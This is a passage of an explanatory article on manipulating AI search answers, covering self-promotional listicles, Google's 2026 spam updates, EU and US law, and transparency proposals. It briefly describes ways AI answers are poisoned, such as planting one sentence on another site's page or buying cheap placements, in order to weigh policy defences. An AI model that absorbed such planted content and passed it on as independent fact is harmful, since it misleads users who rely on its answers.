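| 49% | 191 | About 30,000 | 0.6% |
| 43% | 228 | 2,780 | 8.2% |
| 42% | 76 | 1,980 | 3.8% |
| 38% | 267 | 2,790 | 9.6% |
| 34% | 340 | 7,700 | 4.4% |
| 29% | 10 | 1,700 | 0.6% |

The largest and smallest falls were both at sites where lists made up only 0.6% of the pages, whereas sites with a larger share of lists should generally have lost more if Google had penalised the lists themselves. Many of the companies had also expanded their blogs quickly, and an AI detector classed the articles Ray checked as machine-written. She found other sites that fell without relying on such lists, and reports no comparison with sites that published them and kept their visibility. Google hasn't confirmed her explanation, which she presents as likely but incomplete.

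A list can also influence an AI answer without helping the company that wrote it. Ray later tested 100 searches for business software. *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 83% of the Google AI answers that cited a self-promotional list did not recommend the company that published it. Search Engine Journal puts the figure at 69% and says the answers recommended established market leaders instead.

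The lists may still be useful to their publishers despite these figures. An unknown company might be happy to appear in 17% of such answers, and neither figure comes with an estimate of how often the publisher would have appeared without its list. AI systems also treat these lists differently. Peec, a company that sells data on AI search, analysed 232,000 citations in March 2026 and reported rates for self-promotional lists of 3.6% in ChatGPT and about 10% in both Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. As Rijo points out, Ray has a commercial interest too, because consultancies like hers sell audits and help with recovery from penalties.

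### Who has lost visibility so far?

Google released spam updates in March, June, August and September 2026, compared with one in all of 2025, according to Ray's *Prediction* in Search Engine Journal. These updates change Google's automated systems and can affect many sites at once. Google called the August update a "normal spam update", according to *Is Your Agency's GEO Work Now a Penalty Risk?* (2026), although many in the industry took it for a first action against the manipulation of AI answers.

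GSQi's *Google's August 2026 Spam Update* (2026) describes four anonymous sites that lost visibility in that update. One combined page templates with machine-written text across several countries, and it stopped ranking for more than 200,000 queries. Another copied product data from Amazon and added affiliate links, and it disappeared for more than 14,000 queries. The third had 1.5 million indexed pages, most of which offered little that wasn't available elsewhere. The fourth redirected visitors to risky sites.

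A site that loses rankings in such an update can also drop out of AI Overviews and AI Mode, and out of ChatGPT's answers when ChatGPT relies on Google's results. Google's spam rules can therefore protect users of other companies' products, even though the new wording mentions only Google Search. But all four sites appear to have broken older rules, so their cases don't establish that Google penalised any site specifically for manipulating AI answers.

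Penalties for whole pages or sites also work poorly against some attacks. Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, cites the Cornell Tech study as a reason Google will struggle to stop manipulation at its source. In that study, adding a sentence to someone else's page was enough to change AI reports. If Google removed a Reddit thread because of one planted comment, it would also remove the honest comments, and the manipulator could post in another thread.

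### The same page in London and Dublin

Google's site reputation policy targets outside content placed on a respected site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. A paid review of the Halden in a newspaper's shopping section could fall under it. The policy exempts forums and press release services, so it would not cover many of the platforms that GEO vendors use, though other spam rules can still apply there.

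Since August 30, 2026, manual actions under the policy no longer affect searches made in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein), according to Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). So Google could demote the Halden review for a parent searching in London but not for one searching in Dublin. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* cites a Reuters report that the change was meant to settle a European Commission investigation that could have led to a fine.

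Google objects that an overly broad reading of the EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat other businesses, could prevent it from protecting its search results. But publishers also have a reasonable concern, because a manual action can cost them income and Google judges their sites while competing with them for advertising. Within Europe, Google can still treat a section as separate from the rest of the site, so that it ranks on its own merits. If this works well, it removes the borrowed reputation without a penalty, but the separation isn't automatic and the section takes time to lose the main site's ranking signals.

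### Platforms and volunteer moderators

In October 2026 Google extended its advice on spam in user-generated content to tools that let people publish shared pages or generated content. Search Engine Journal's *Google Signals A Wider Crackdown On UGC SEO Spam* says these services may face manual action over what their users publish. Google advises them to exclude pages meant only for direct sharing from search engines by default.

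If a chatbot lets users share its answers as public web pages, keeping those pages out of the search index could close one small route for a feedback loop, because later searches wouldn't find them. Answers that writers copy into articles could still be indexed. On October 1, Google added advice for those writers that it is "critical" to check AI-generated content manually before publishing it. Such checks slowed the loop in the growth model, but Google can't easily tell who has made them.

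Volunteers do much of the checking on Reddit and Wikipedia. Reddit's moderators delete spam to help their communities, which also helps AI systems that read the remaining comments. OpenAI has a licensing deal with Reddit, but the moderators are unpaid. They also can't easily tell which of thousands of old threads an AI system relies on. Google already gives site owners a report on how their content performs in its AI features. Reddit could pass the relevant part to moderators so they know which threads to watch.

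Wikipedia requires paid editors to disclose who pays them. In 2025, its English-language edition adopted a rule that lets administrators quickly delete pages with clear signs of unreviewed machine writing, such as references that don't exist. The deletion rule helps against careless use of chatbots, but it would not catch a well-written false claim about the Halden that cites the planted review, because that review exists.

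### What the law covers

EU consumer law bans companies from paying for promotion disguised as editorial content. The Halden review fits that description, whether or not an AI system reads it. In the United States, undisclosed payment for a review can count as deceptive advertising. A Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 also bans fake consumer reviews and prohibits companies from presenting review sites they control as independent.

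The American rule on fake reviews offers a clearer test for self-promotional lists than Google's policy does. A purifier maker that ranks itself first on a blog under its own name hasn't hidden who wrote the list, although it may still be making false claims. If it publishes the same list on a site called Nursery Air Experts and hides its ownership, it breaks the rule. But the rule was designed for people who see the page itself, and an AI answer can repeat the ranking without mentioning that the winner wrote it, even when the company has disclosed it.

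Chinese law applies more directly to the vendors. The Anti-Unfair Competition Law bans businesses from false commercial promotion and from helping others carry it out. A GEO company that invents test results for a client could therefore be liable along with the client. But liability may be difficult to prove when the posts come from accounts with no visible connection to either company.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Google Search and Bing, to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The assessment must consider deliberate manipulation of the service. These risks include threats to public health and elections, so a campaign of fake medical studies might qualify, but a false claim about a purifier's noise is unlikely to. The search engines must also pay for independent audits, and the European Commission can fine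 them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

### Would more transparency help?

AI companies could publish how often each of their products cites each domain. Outsiders could then see sudden changes, or a company's preference for its own sites, without running thousands of queries. Manipulators would learn little new about where to post, because Liu and colleagues identified the favoured platforms with 120 questions and vendors can do the same. Monthly totals by broad topic would be useful to researchers without revealing which page to target for a particular question.

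Access to retrieval logs would be more valuable, because only the logs show which pages a system read but did not cite. With them, researchers could check whether a claim about the Halden came through the shopping guides or directly from the original review. Logs also contain private questions, and removing personal details from them costs money. As a compromise, the company could run researchers' analyses on its own computers and release only the totals. The Digital Services Act already lets approved researchers request data from very large search engines to study systemic risks. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU's AI Act separately requires developers to publish information about their training data. That requirement does not cover the pages behind a particular answer.

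A third proposal is a label that warns users when an answer has few sources. It would have helped the first parent who asked about nursery purifiers, because the laboratory claim came from a single review. Six months later, three guides made the same claim, so a label based on the number of pages would have disappeared. Such a label would also be cheap to evade, as Liu and colleagues' $14 purchase showed. To be useful, the label would have to count independent origins, which is much harder. A simpler version could mark claims that come from the manufacturer or for which the system found no independent test. Claude did something similar in its answer about the village of Volnoye.

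None of these measures produces the missing noise test, and AI search may weaken the incentive to publish one. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that publishers could lose visitors, and therefore advertising revenue, if people read AI answers instead of the original pages. Licensing deals can replace some of that income. OpenAI's deal with News Corp, for example, is worth an estimated $250 million over five years. However, the researchers consider it unrealistic for every small publisher to negotiate with every AI company, and a small laboratory that tests nursery purifiers would have the same problem.
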